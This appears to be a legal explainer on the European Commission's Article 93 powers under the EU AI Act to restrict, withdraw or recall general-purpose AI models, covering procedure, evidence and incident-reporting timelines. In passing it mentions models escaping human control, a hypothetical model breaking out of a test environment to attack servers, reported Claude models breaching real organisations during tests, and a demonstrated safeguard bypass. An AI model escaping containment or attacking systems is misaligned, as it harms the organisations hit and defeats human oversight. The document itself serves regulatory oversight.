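# How the European Commission can restrict or recall a general-purpose AI model, and how long it would take

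## What can the Commission order, and against which models?

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of it covers AI systems, meaning finished products such as a recruitment tool or a chatbot. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which many of those products are built on. National authorities do most of the enforcement for AI systems, but only the European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces the rules on general-purpose models.

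Apart from fines, the Commission's strongest power over these models is in Article 93. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, which reproduces the law with its amendments up to 27 July 2026, the Commission may make three kinds of request to a model's provider "where necessary and appropriate". It may request steps to comply with the basic duties on documentation, copyright and representation in the EU. It may request measures to reduce a systemic risk, once an evaluation has raised serious concern about one. Under point (c), it may request that the provider "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Commission can fine a provider that does not comply, so it is fair to call these requests orders.

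### Which models the power covers

Article 3 of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into many downstream products. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

"Significant generality" is hard to measure, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use an indicative test based on computation. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer) and if it can generate text, speech, or images or video from text. Developers use roughly that much computation to train a model with a billion parameters. However, a model that only transcribes speech does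 not qualify even if its developer used 10^24 FLOP to train it, and a smaller model qualifies if it is unusually versatile.

A narrower class is general-purpose models with systemic risk. The definition ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the chain of products built on the model. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* lists the Commission's examples: incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material, models escaping human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people,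 and damage to fundamental rights.

Models enter this class by two routes, usually through the amount of computation used to train them. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the figure in the general test. The provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model crosses the threshold or the provider learns that it will. Since developers allocate computing capacity in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run starts. In principle, the Commission should therefore know about most of these models well before anyone in Europe can buy access to them.

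A provider may attach arguments that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason for leaving a model out of the class, because in its view a model with good safeguards still has the risk that the safeguards address. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments.

The Commission can also place a model in the class by designating it under Article 52, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, a formal warning from the scientific panel of independent experts. It bases the decision on the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the model's size, capabilities and number of users. The provider can ask for a reassessment only if it has new reasons, and no sooner than six months after the designation.

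The boundary of the class can move because, as the Commission has written, "most advanced" does not refer to a fixed level. The Commission can also change the 10^25 compute threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarises an internal note seen by the news service MLex, the Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of this threshold, while it set aside work on the systemic-risk criteria.

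On the wording of Article 93(1), the Commission could request the withdrawal of a general-purpose model that nobody has classified as a systemic risk. Point (b), on mitigation measures, mentions systemic risk, but point (c), which covers withdrawal, refers simply to "the model". In practice the Commission would have to show that so severe a measure was necessary and appropriate, which is far easier with a model whose dangers put it in the systemic-risk class. An emergency order against a model outside that class seems unlikely, though the text does not exclude it.

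The European Commission's guidelines treat the large pre-training run, the long first stage of training that gives a model its general abilities, as the start of a model's life. Whatever the provider later builds from that run, before or after release, counts as the same model. An order against a model could therefore cover every version built from the same run, including a lightly retrained successor with a new name. This is an inference, because the Commission wrote the passage to explain providers' duties, not the scope of its own orders. The guidelines also do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

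### Who the provider is

The Commission addresses a measure to the provider, wherever it is based. The provider is the company or other body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether for payment or free of charge. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) lists Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral as examples. A provider from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a model on the market, which gives the Commission a contact there. Providers of free and open-source models below the systemic-risk class are exempt from this requirement, so they may have no representative in the EU.

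A company that modifies someone else's model can also become a provider, but seldom does. The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original, and the Commission expected few modifications to meet it. Ordinary fine-tuning, in which a firm adapts an existing model by training it further on its own data, takes far less.

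### Who decides

The AI Office monitors providers of general-purpose models, gathers evidence and runs evaluations. It is part of the Commission, not a separate agency. Under the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, any reference in the Act to the AI Office legally means the Commission.

The AI Board and the scientific panel also have a role, but Article 93 gives neither a part in the final decision. The AI Office must consult the Board, which is made up of member state representatives, before it evaluates a model. The Board and the AI Office also assess together whether a voluntary code of practice is good enough for providers to rely on. The panel's 60 independent experts advise the AI Office and can send it qualified alerts. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reported that the panel had held its first meeting by the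 end of July 2026, and that the AI Office had appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its Lead Scientific Adviser. A member state that wants a model off the market has to persuade the Commission. Its market surveillance authority, the national body that polices unsafe products, can ask the Commission to use its powers.

National authorities still supervise most AI systems, including most products that contain another company's model. When the same company makes both the model and the system, typically a chatbot running on the company's own model, the AI Office supervises the system too. *The EU AI Act*, an overview by the law firm Orrick, notes that the Commission then has the powers of a market surveillance authority, including site inspections, which it lacks when it deals with the model alone.

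### Since when

Providers of general-purpose models have had duties since 2 August 2025. The Commission could not enforce them for the first year, although it could already designate models as posing systemic risk. Its powers to demand information, evaluate models, request measures and impose fines began on 2 August 2026.

Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The annotated text of *Article 111* shows that the Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments that postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems in July 2026, left this date in place. The European Commission applies the transition to such models throughout their lifecycle. Given the broad notion of a model, a version released in 2026 would therefore seem to share the older model's grace period if it came from the same pre-training run as a product released in early 2025.

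It is less clear whether the grace period also protects an old model from withdrawal. The Commission could hardly base a measure on a breach of duties that the provider does not yet have to meet in full. But the transitional rule postpones the provider's obligations and does not mention the Commission's powers, so the Commission could arguably request withdrawal before August 2027 if it relied on the model's danger instead of a breach.

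### Two words that the Act defines for something else

Article 3 defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, not for models. Withdrawal is any measure that aims to prevent an AI system in the supply chain from becoming available on the market. Recall is any measure that aims at "the return to the provider or taking out of service or disabling the use" of a system that deployers, the people and organisations that use it, already have. The Digital Omnibus amended Article 3 but left both definitions limited to AI systems, according to the marked-up text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*.

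The definitions support restriction more clearly. Article 3 does not define the word itself, but it does define what the provider must restrict, "making available on the market", and that definition expressly includes general-purpose models. It means supplying a model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays.

The natural solution is to apply the Act's definitions of "withdraw" and "recall" for AI systems to models as well. The European Commission has already done this with "serious incident", which the Act also defines only for AI systems, even though providers of systemic-risk models must report serious incidents. Its guidelines apply the events in that definition to models and add serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model's parameters. The Commission would probably treat "withdraw" and "recall" the same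 way. On that reading, restriction limits the supply of a model, withdrawal ends its supply, and recall takes back or disables what the provider has already supplied.

A provider could still contest how far a recall extends. The recall definition covers systems in the hands of deployers, but a model often goes first to another company that builds products with it, which the Act calls a downstream provider. The purpose of a recall suggests that it should also reach that company's customers, but the wording leaves room for argument. In an emergency, the Commission should avoid this dispute by specifying in the order what the provider must switch off, and for whom.

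### What each measure would mean in practice

The effect of an order depends mostly on where the model physically runs. The grid below applies the definitions by analogy to three common ways of supplying a model. No court has yet confirmed this reading of the law.

| How the model reaches users | Restriction | Withdrawal | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through an API (the provider runs the model and customers send it requests over the internet) | The provider limits EU access to certain customers, uses or volumes | The provider stops supplying EU customers, or on a narrow reading only new ones | The provider switches off all existing EU access |
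| Inside other firms' products | The provider supplies fewer firms, or allows fewer kinds of product | No further firm receives the model for products on the EU market | Products already in use in the EU lose the model |
| As downloadable weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) | The provider allows downloads only to certain users | The provider takes the weights down for EU users | The provider asks people who hold copies to delete them |

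**API access.** A model offered through an API is easy to restrict because the provider keeps it on its own computers and can change who has access. Anthropic voluntarily restricted Claude Mythos, a model with unusual skill at finding software flaws. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* describes how the company gave access only to selected and vetted partners to reduce the risk of misuse. A restriction under Article 93 could look much the same.

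Withdrawal and recall are almost the same for a model offered through an API. Customers never hold a copy, and each day of service is a new act of supply, so ending the supply also ends the use. The provider would still have to tell EU customers from others, presumably by billing address and network location. Some users would get around that with a foreign account, but the great majority of businesses would not.

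Larger providers also sell access through other companies' cloud services, and some install copies on a customer's own infrastructure. The Commission counts both as placing a model on the market. In both cases the provider needs somebody else to act, and the speed of a recall depends on contracts and on technical controls the provider built in beforehand.

**Models inside other products.** When a company builds a product on another company's model and sells it in the EU, one company is the provider of the model and the other is the provider of the AI system. An Article 93 measure binds only the model's provider. If the product sends requests to that provider's API, the provider can cut off access, and the product stops working or its maker switches to a different model. If the product contains its own copy of the model, the provider can only instruct the maker to remove it. If the maker refuses,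 the Commission cannot use Article 93 against it unless the maker has modified the model so heavily that it has become a model provider itself. Otherwise, national authorities would have to act against the product under the rules for AI systems.

Mondaq compares a systemic-risk model with a jet engine that many different aircraft can use. A widely used model may be built into customer service desks, programming tools and office software at thousands of firms that have done nothing wrong, and withdrawing it would cut them all off at once. The Commission therefore has a reason to prefer a narrower restriction, such as blocking a single capability, when that would remove the danger.

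**Downloadable weights.** Restriction and withdrawal still have some effect here. The provider can require an identity check on its download page, or remove the files from that page and from any public repository it uploaded them to. The Commission regards the company that uploads a model as the provider, not the repository that hosts it, so the request would go to the company.

Recalling a model is harder once people have downloaded its weights, because they can run it on their own hardware without any further contact with the provider. The provider cannot switch those copies off and may not know who has them. A free and open-source licence adds a legal obstacle. Under the Commission's conditions for such a licence, everyone may use, modify and redistribute the model, and the original provider will not use its intellectual property to restrict that use. The provider has therefore already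 given away most of the rights it would need to recall the copies. The conditions do permit narrow safety terms, and providers with more restrictive licences keep more control, but even they would have to find the copies first.

The Act's exemptions for open-source models do not cover models with systemic risk, and Article 93 makes no exception for models with public weights. The Commission can therefore make the same request as for a closed model, but it cannot expect the same result. Modified copies are a further problem, because most people who publish them stay far below the one-third threshold and so are not providers. The Commission often has nobody it can address under Article 93 who is also likely to control those copies.

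EU legislators recognised this difference in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, which bans AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. Its recital 12 distinguishes providers that keep effective control, for instance through a platform or web interface, and provides that corrective measures must be reasonable given how a system was released, with open-source releases as the example. The recital concerns a different rule and does not limit Article 93. Still, a provider of downloadable weights would surely rely on it to argue that its obligation ends once it has removed the files and told users to stop using them. The useful time to issue an order against an open-weight model is therefore before release or very soon after it.

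### How far the order reaches

Restriction and withdrawal both concern "the market", which in the Act means the EU market. The definition of recall contains no such limit, but the Act as a whole does. Its rules on general-purpose models apply to providers that place them on the market in the Union, according to the text of Article 2 in ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. An order therefore covers the supply of the model in the EU, not the provider's servers elsewhere. A company in California could comply in full while keeping the weights, continuing to train the model and selling access to everyone outside the EU.

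A model can count as being on the EU market even if its provider does not sell it there. The European Commission counts some internal use as placing on the market, if a company uses the model in processes that are essential for a service to third parties or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A provider therefore could not take a model off sale and keep running it behind its European services. If a provider supplies its model to a firm outside the EU and that firm sells a product containing the model inside the EU, the Commission also treats the model as being on the EU market, and its maker as the provider. The maker can avoid this by clearly and unequivocally excluding the EU from the model's distribution and use. The firm that sells the product then becomes the model's provider, with all the duties that follow. After a withdrawal, a provider would have good reason to write that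 exclusion into its contracts, and the Commission could then direct orders to the firm selling any product that entered the EU anyway.

An order under Article 93 would not protect people in the EU from what others do with the model elsewhere. Someone outside the EU who uses it to attack a European hospital's network would keep their access, because they are not a customer on the EU market.

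## Which steps must come before an order?

The Act requires very few steps before the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission must judge the measure "necessary and appropriate" and, except in an emergency, hear the provider first. The wording of Article 93 does not require it to evaluate the model, hold formal talks or try a milder measure. Several commentators nevertheless describe withdrawal as the last stage of an escalation, and a provider that received an order early would surely argue that the Commission had skipped the earlier stages. No court has ruled on whether the Commission must go through those stages.

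### What the wording requires and what it allows

All three kinds of request in Article 93(1) must be "necessary and appropriate", but only point (b), on mitigation measures, adds a further condition. The Commission must first have evaluated the model under Article 92, and that evaluation must have raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk in the EU.

Under Article 93(2), the AI Office "may" start a structured dialogue, meaning formal talks with the provider, before the Commission requests a measure, but it doesn't have to. Such talks are also optional at two earlier points, before a formal request for information, as the summary on the European Commission's *Article 91* page explains, and before the Commission asks for access to the model.

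According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office must consult the AI Board before it evaluates a model. It may evaluate a provider's compliance with the Act only if the answers to its information requests were insufficient, and it may investigate systemic risks only in a model that belongs to the systemic-risk class. So if the law required an evaluation before every withdrawal, the Office would also have to consult the member states through the Board and, in a compliance case, request information first.

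The Commission can issue an order without first opening proceedings for a fine. Article 5 of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Procedural Regulation on evaluations and fines, allows it to use its other powers over model providers before it opens such proceedings. The preliminary findings that it must send before a fine are therefore not required for a withdrawal.

### Can the Commission skip the evaluation?

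The main argument that the Commission can order a withdrawal without first evaluating the model is that point (b) requires an evaluation before mitigation measures, while point (c), on withdrawal, does not. Lawyers usually treat such a difference within a single sentence as deliberate.

The drafting history gives this some support. Article 68k of the draft that member states' representatives endorsed on 2 February 2024 already made mitigation measures, but not withdrawal, conditional on an evaluation. The drafters later removed a clumsy phrase from point (b) and replaced a cross-reference in point (a), but left point (c) unchanged. These edits kept the contrast, but they look like editorial corrections, so they do not prove that anybody reconsidered the substance.

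The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that publishes a guide to the Act, also lists the three kinds of measure separately and mentions an evaluation only for mitigation. It adds that after a qualified alert, the AI Office by law has at most two weeks to decide whether to use its powers under Articles 91 to 93. That rule seems to imply that the AI Office could go straight from an alert to a request for measures, although it would also make sense if only the milder requests were available that early.

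There is also a practical reason to think that an evaluation need not come before every withdrawal order. An evaluation depends on the provider giving access to its model. If every withdrawal had to wait for one, a provider could delay the order by refusing access, and the Commission could respond only with a fine, which takes much longer. The legislators are very unlikely to have wanted providers to be able to protect themselves this way.

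Commentators who describe an escalation are right about the normal course of a case. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes information requests, evaluations and measures as three powers "designed to escalate in sequence", with withdrawal reserved for the most extreme case. A law-firm note on Mondaq about the AI Office's first information requests gives a similar order, in which insufficient answers lead to an evaluation, then corrective measures, and in serious cases a restriction. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) presents withdrawal, recall and restriction as following once an authority has identified an infringement. But none of these commentators considers whether the law forbids the Commission to skip a stage, so they are weak authority against the wording of the law.

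A better argument for the provider is that the legislators must have expected at least as much evidence for a harsher measure as for a milder one. It would be strange if the Commission needed an evaluation to ask for a better safety filter but could take the whole model off the market without one.

The Commission could reasonably argue that it needs to know less about a model to stop sales than to request a particular mitigation. To request a mitigation, it has to tell the company how to change its product, which requires detailed knowledge of how the model works. To stop sales, it needs to know only that the model is dangerous and that no lesser measure would remove the danger in time. It may know this without an evaluation, for example from the provider's own incident report.

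Recital 164 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94 Procedural Rights of Economic Operators of the General-Purpose AI Model*, does not settle whether restriction, withdrawal and recall also require an identified systemic risk. It mentions mitigation measures "in the case of identified systemic risks" and then adds restriction, withdrawal and recall without repeating the qualification. Article 93 follows the same pattern. In any case, a recital helps courts interpret a law but cannot add a condition that the law lacks.

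The rules on AI systems favour the Commission more clearly, because they prescribe a sequence of steps and the legislators did not prescribe one for models. Under Article 79, a national authority that suspects that a system presents a risk must evaluate it, and requires corrective action, withdrawal or recall if it finds a breach. For formal defects such as missing documentation, the summary on the European Commission's *Article 83* page says that the authority first sets the provider a deadline to correct the defect, and restricts or withdraws the system only if the defect persists.

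The stronger reading is that point (c) stands alone, so an evaluation is probably not a legal precondition for withdrawal. In many cases, though, the Commission could not justify a withdrawal without one.

### Does there have to be a breach?

A provider could also argue that the Commission may withdraw a model only if the provider has broken the Act. Recital 164 supports this argument because it describes requests for measures as a way of making "compliance with the obligations" enforceable. Article 82 also supports it, since it expressly allows national authorities to act against a high-risk AI system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous, and the chapter on model providers has no equivalent.

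However, point (c) does not mention a breach, and point (b) depends on a risk instead of an infringement. The Commission would rather avoid this argument, and it usually can, because Article 55 obliges providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk. If a model is so dangerous that it has to leave the market, the Commission will almost always have grounds to say that its provider did not mitigate the risk enough.

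The main exception is an older model whose provider is still in the grace period. In that case, the outcome could depend on whether the Commission needs a breach to issue an order, which is disputed.

### What proportionality demands

"Necessary and appropriate" expresses proportionality, a general principle of EU law that would bind the Commission even if Article 93 did not mention it. EU courts check in turn that the measure can achieve its aim, that no less burdensome measure would work equally well, and that the burden is not excessive compared with the aim.

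The Commission must therefore consider milder measures before it withdraws a model, but it does not have to try them first. If a new filter would take a month to build and the danger is immediate, the Commission can explain this in the order and stop supply in the meantime. It must also justify its choice among the measures in point (c), because restricting the model to vetted customers burdens the provider less than a withdrawal and would work just as well against some dangers.

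A recent American case shows the kind of dispute to expect. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that on 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, after somebody demonstrated a way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It objected that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. By 1 July it had restored access worldwide, after training a classifier (a smaller program that screens requests) to block the method.

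The government acted under export-control powers, so the case is no precedent for the AI Act. But each of Anthropic's objections would also be an argument about proportionality under Article 93. If other models on the EU market can do the same thing, withdrawing one of them may achieve little. If a classifier can block the dangerous use within three weeks, the Commission would have to explain why it needed an indefinite withdrawal rather than a restriction until the classifier was ready.

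How much evidence the Commission needs depends on the kind of danger. If a provider has not published the required summary of its training data, it can still do so. The Commission should therefore normally request compliance under point (a) first, and withdrawal would be hard to defend unless the provider kept refusing. If outside researchers claim that a model gives usable instructions for a biological weapon and the provider denies it, the Commission could hardly order a withdrawal without testing the claim, and an evaluation is the obvious way to do that.

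An evaluation adds much less when nobody disputes the facts. If a provider itself reported that its model had broken out of a test environment and attacked other companies' servers, the Commission would not need its own tests to establish the danger, though it would still need to ask whether a restriction was enough. The Commission should also be able to act without an evaluation when a provider refuses access. It would then have to rely on what it already knew, and it could reasonably give little weight to the provider's unsupported assurances.

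Proportionality also limits how long an order may last, although Article 93 sets no expiry date and no procedure for lifting a measure. Perez finds the same gap in most laws on stopping AI systems, which almost entirely neglect how operation may resume. The Commission would have to lift a measure once it was no longer necessary, so the order should state the conditions for lifting it. A provider that knows exactly what it must fix also has less reason to challenge the order in court.

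### Does a "request" bind the provider?

The Future of Life Institute argues that providers must comply with requests under Article 93, because Article 53(3) obliges them to cooperate with the Commission when it uses its powers under the Act. As the institute points out, Article 93 itself does not state this duty. The word "request" also suggests that a provider could decline. For information requests and evaluations, the Act does say that the provider "shall" supply what the Commission asks for.

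The fines are clearer evidence that measures requested under Article 93 are binding. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently "failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93". Perez reaches the same conclusion. He examined forty AI governance instruments, including laws, technical standards and company frameworks, and found a binding requirement to stop something in only seven. Article 93(1)(c) was the only binding provision aimed at general-purpose models.

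Mondaq describes two forms of information request for the AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly. A company may ignore a simple request, although the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. The AI Office can also demand the information by formal decision. Requests under Article 93 have no voluntary form, and the Commission can fine a company for refusing one.

In the February 2024 draft, point (b) contained the words "require a provider to implement mitigation measures". The legislators deleted "require", which repaired the grammar. With the opening words of the paragraph, the draft would have allowed the Commission to "request providers to require a provider" to do something, which makes no sense. A provider might argue that the legislators deleted the word because they wanted something softer, but the grammatical error makes this unconvincing.

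The form a request under Article 93 must take is less clear. When the Commission asks for access to a model, the request has to state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the possible fines. Article 2 of the Commission's Procedural Regulation treats that request as a decision, which under the EU treaties binds whoever it addresses. No equivalent rule covers Article 93 requests, and the article uses the word "decision" only for commitments. The Commission would be wise to order a withdrawal by formal decision, with reasons and a deadline, rather than by ordinary letter. That would leave no doubt that the provider had to comply and could challenge the order in court.

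A binding request still depends on the provider to carry it out. Article 93 does not allow the Commission to switch off a model or cut off access itself. If the provider refuses, the Commission has to begin separate proceedings for a fine.

### Why point (a) leaves out Article 55

Point (a) covers only the basic duties in Articles 53 and 54. Article 55 also requires providers of systemic-risk models to test them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and intrusion. Point (a) does not mention these duties, even though they are the most relevant to safety.

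Other provisions of the Act do cover the Article 55 obligations. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information* shows that the Commission can ask for the documents that providers prepare under both Article 53 and Article 55. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the whole chapter on general-purpose models, which includes Article 55, and the Commission can fine providers for infringing any "relevant provisions" of the Act.

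The February 2024 draft suggests that the gap is deliberate. Its point (a) referred to the chapter of obligations for providers of general-purpose models, while the additional duties for systemic-risk models were in a separate chapter. The omission therefore does not come from the final renumbering of the articles. The legislators probably meant the Commission to deal with systemic risk under point (b), after an evaluation, because requests to change a model's safeguards interfere more with a company's work than requests for paperwork.

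If so, the result is awkward when a provider protects its model's weights badly and the Commission learns this from the provider's own documents. Point (a) does not cover the breach, and point (b) is not available until the Commission has evaluated the model. The Commission can use point (c) or fine the provider, but a fine leaves the weights exposed in the meantime. If point (c) also depended on an evaluation, the Commission could not request any measure against a clear breach of Article 55 until it had completed one. This is another reason to think that point (c) does not require an evaluation.

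The Commission could work around the gap by requesting a restriction that lasts until the provider has fixed its security. This would formally be a measure under point (c), but in practice it would push the provider to comply with Article 55. The provider might object that the Commission was using point (c) to avoid the evaluation that point (b) requires. That objection would be somewhat persuasive if the restriction served only to pressure the provider, and much less so if selling the model in its present state was itself dangerous.

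### Structured dialogue and binding commitments

The Act does not set the length, format or participants of the structured dialogue, and the Procedural Regulation adds no detail. A provider has no right to demand a dialogue, and nothing in Article 93 prevents the Commission from ending one and issuing an order. In an emergency, the AI Office can skip the dialogue.

The Commission normally has five years to fine a provider for a breach. The one legal effect of an invitation to a dialogue is to restart that period under Article 10 of the Procedural Regulation, though the total cannot normally exceed ten years. A provider therefore cannot escape a fine by drawing out the talks.

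These talks are different from the informal "technical compliance dialogues" that the AI Office has held with providers since 2025. On its question-and-answer page *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls the informal dialogues "a first tool of choice" and writes that it may use its formal powers where they are not sufficient. A provider that received an order without any earlier conversation could quote this, but the page describes a general practice and does not promise a dialogue in every case, so it would not prevent an urgent order.

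A structured dialogue can also end the case. The procedure under Article 93(3) has three stages:

1. During the dialogue, the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments to implement mitigation measures against a systemic risk in the EU.
2. The Commission examines the offer. It is free to reject it and request a measure instead.
3. If the Commission is satisfied, it makes the commitments binding by decision and declares that there are no further grounds for action.

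Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where a company can settle an investigation by offering to change its conduct, without a formal finding that it broke the law. By settling, the provider avoids an order and keeps some control over the technical solution, and the Commission does not have to prove that a harsher measure is necessary. Christoph thinks the tool could be powerful if the Commission uses it early and openly, but warns that vague, non-binding assurances would lead providers to think the AI Office wants to avoid confrontation.

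Commitments could restrict a model with the provider's consent. A provider might offer to sell a model only to vetted customers until it has built better safeguards, and the Commission could make that promise binding. Having agreed to the terms, the provider would have little reason to contest them. This may be the quickest formal route when a provider cooperates, though the speed depends entirely on the provider. Unlike the dialogue itself, commitments can cover only the mitigation of systemic risks, so a provider accused of breaching the copyright rules cannot use them to end its case.

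The declaration that there are no further grounds for action is not permanent. Under Article 6 of the Procedural Regulation, the Commission can reopen closed proceedings for a fine if the provider breaks its commitments, the measures prove ineffective, the Commission relied on misleading information or the systemic risk changes significantly. The article covers only fines, but it would be odd if the Commission could reopen those proceedings and still be bound by its declaration when it wanted a withdrawal.

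The Act does not state clearly whether the Commission can fine a provider for breaking a commitment. The relevant clause in Article 101 covers measures "requested" under Article 93, and a provider could object that the Commission never requested the commitment because the provider offered it. The Procedural Regulation suggests that a fine is possible, because the proceedings it lets the Commission reopen are for fines. The Commission could also penalise the breach of Article 55 that led to the commitments. To avoid the dispute over Article 101, it could formally request the promised measures in the same decision that accepts the provider's offer.

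### Every step, and whether the law requires it

The table applies to a restriction, withdrawal or recall under point (c). "Disputed" means the wording does not require the step, but a provider has a serious argument that the law does.

| Step | Status | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Informal compliance dialogue | Optional | The Commission's usual first step, but no law requires it |
| Qualified alert from the scientific panel | Optional | The Commission can act without one |
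| Classification of the model as a systemic risk | Optional | Point (c) refers only to "the model"; binding commitments are available only for models in this class |
| Request for information | Optional | The AI Office needs insufficient answers only before an evaluation of compliance |
| Consultation of the AI Board | Optional | Compulsory only if the AI Office evaluates the model |
| Evaluation of the model | Disputed | Compulsory for mitigation measures under point (b); point (c) does not mention it |
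| Finding that the provider broke the Act | Disputed | Point (c) does not mention a breach, but recital 164 links measures to compliance |
| Structured dialogue | Optional | The AI Office "may" start one |
| Decision on commitments | Optional | The Commission may reject any offer |
| Assessment that the measure is necessary and appropriate | Compulsory | Article 93(1) and the general principle of proportionality |
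| Considering milder measures | Compulsory | Part of the test of necessity |
| Trying milder measures first | Disputed | Unnecessary if they would clearly fail or come too late |
| Hearing the provider | Compulsory, except in urgent cases | Article 94 applies the hearing rules of the Market Surveillance Regulation |
| Giving reasons for the order | Compulsory | The same rules require the exact grounds |
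| Issuing the order as a formal decision | Disputed | Article 93 uses the word "decision" only for commitments |
| Opening proceedings for a fine | Optional | The Commission can request measures before it opens them |
| Sending preliminary findings | Optional | Compulsory only before a fine |

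## How does the AI Office gather evidence, and how long does that take?

Even if the Commission can withdraw a model without evaluating it first, it needs evidence because it has to explain why the measure is necessary. The quickest evidence usually comes from the provider, since most large providers have promised to report serious incidents within two to fifteen days. An evaluation by the AI Office would probably take about three months in an ordinary case, or two to four weeks if the Office tested a single dangerous capability as fast as it could. Both figures are estimates, because the Act sets no time limit for evaluations.

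### Incident reports from providers

Article 55 obliges providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", which leaves the number of days open. The numbers come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that the Commission has approved as a way to show compliance. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), sets a deadline for the first report that depends on the harm:

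| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft or escape of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

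These are presumably calendar days, because the Code uses "business days" elsewhere. A provider must report if it reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm, even without proof. It may report later in exceptional circumstances.

The provider has five days to report from when it learns that its model played a part, even if it discovers the intrusion a month afterwards. Companies do not always notice at once what their models are doing. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) reports that on 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had breached real organisations during security tests. A misconfiguration had left the supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet. In a case like that, more than five days could easily pass before anybody notices.

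The first report covers the course of the incident, the harm, the model, the provider's response and any action it recommends to the AI Office. The provider can send its analysis of the causes later. It has to update the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that. To choose between a restriction and a full withdrawal, the Commission would want to know which safeguards failed and why. The first report may not contain that, so if the Commission needed to decide quickly, it would have to ask the provider for it.

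Some dangerous events may never be reported. The Code defines a "near miss" as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Providers include patterns of near misses when they report an actual incident, but they apparently have no duty to report a near miss on its own.

The reporting deadlines apply only to companies that signed the Code's safety chapter. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories, while X signed only the safety chapter and Meta did not sign at all. Meta therefore has only the general duty to report without undue delay. The AI Office could still use the Code's deadlines as a guide to what counts as "undue", though Meta could argue for a longer period.

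Signatories also send the AI Office a Model Report, which sets out their assessment of a model's systemic risks and the safeguards against them. When an incident happens, the Office should therefore already have the provider's account of what could go wrong. On the first day, it can compare that account with what happened.

### Alerts from the scientific panel

According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the scientific panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. The alert must give the provider's contact point, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons.

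The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) governs the panel and sets out the procedure for alerts. Members can start preparing an alert at any time, but a simple majority of the whole panel, 31 of its 60 members, has to approve it. The panel's rules must also provide for a silence procedure, in which a proposal passes unless members object by a deadline, so a vote doesn't have to wait for a meeting. An urgent alert based on public evidence could probably be ready within a week, though this is an estimate and assumes that somebody on the panel drops other work to write it.

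The AI Office must by law process an alert within two weeks of receiving it in complete form. If the Office asks for more information, the alert does not count as complete until that information arrives, so a poorly documented alert could take much longer. The Office must inform the AI Board before it launches any measure. If it launches one, three panel members (a rapporteur and two contributors) advise the Commission on it.

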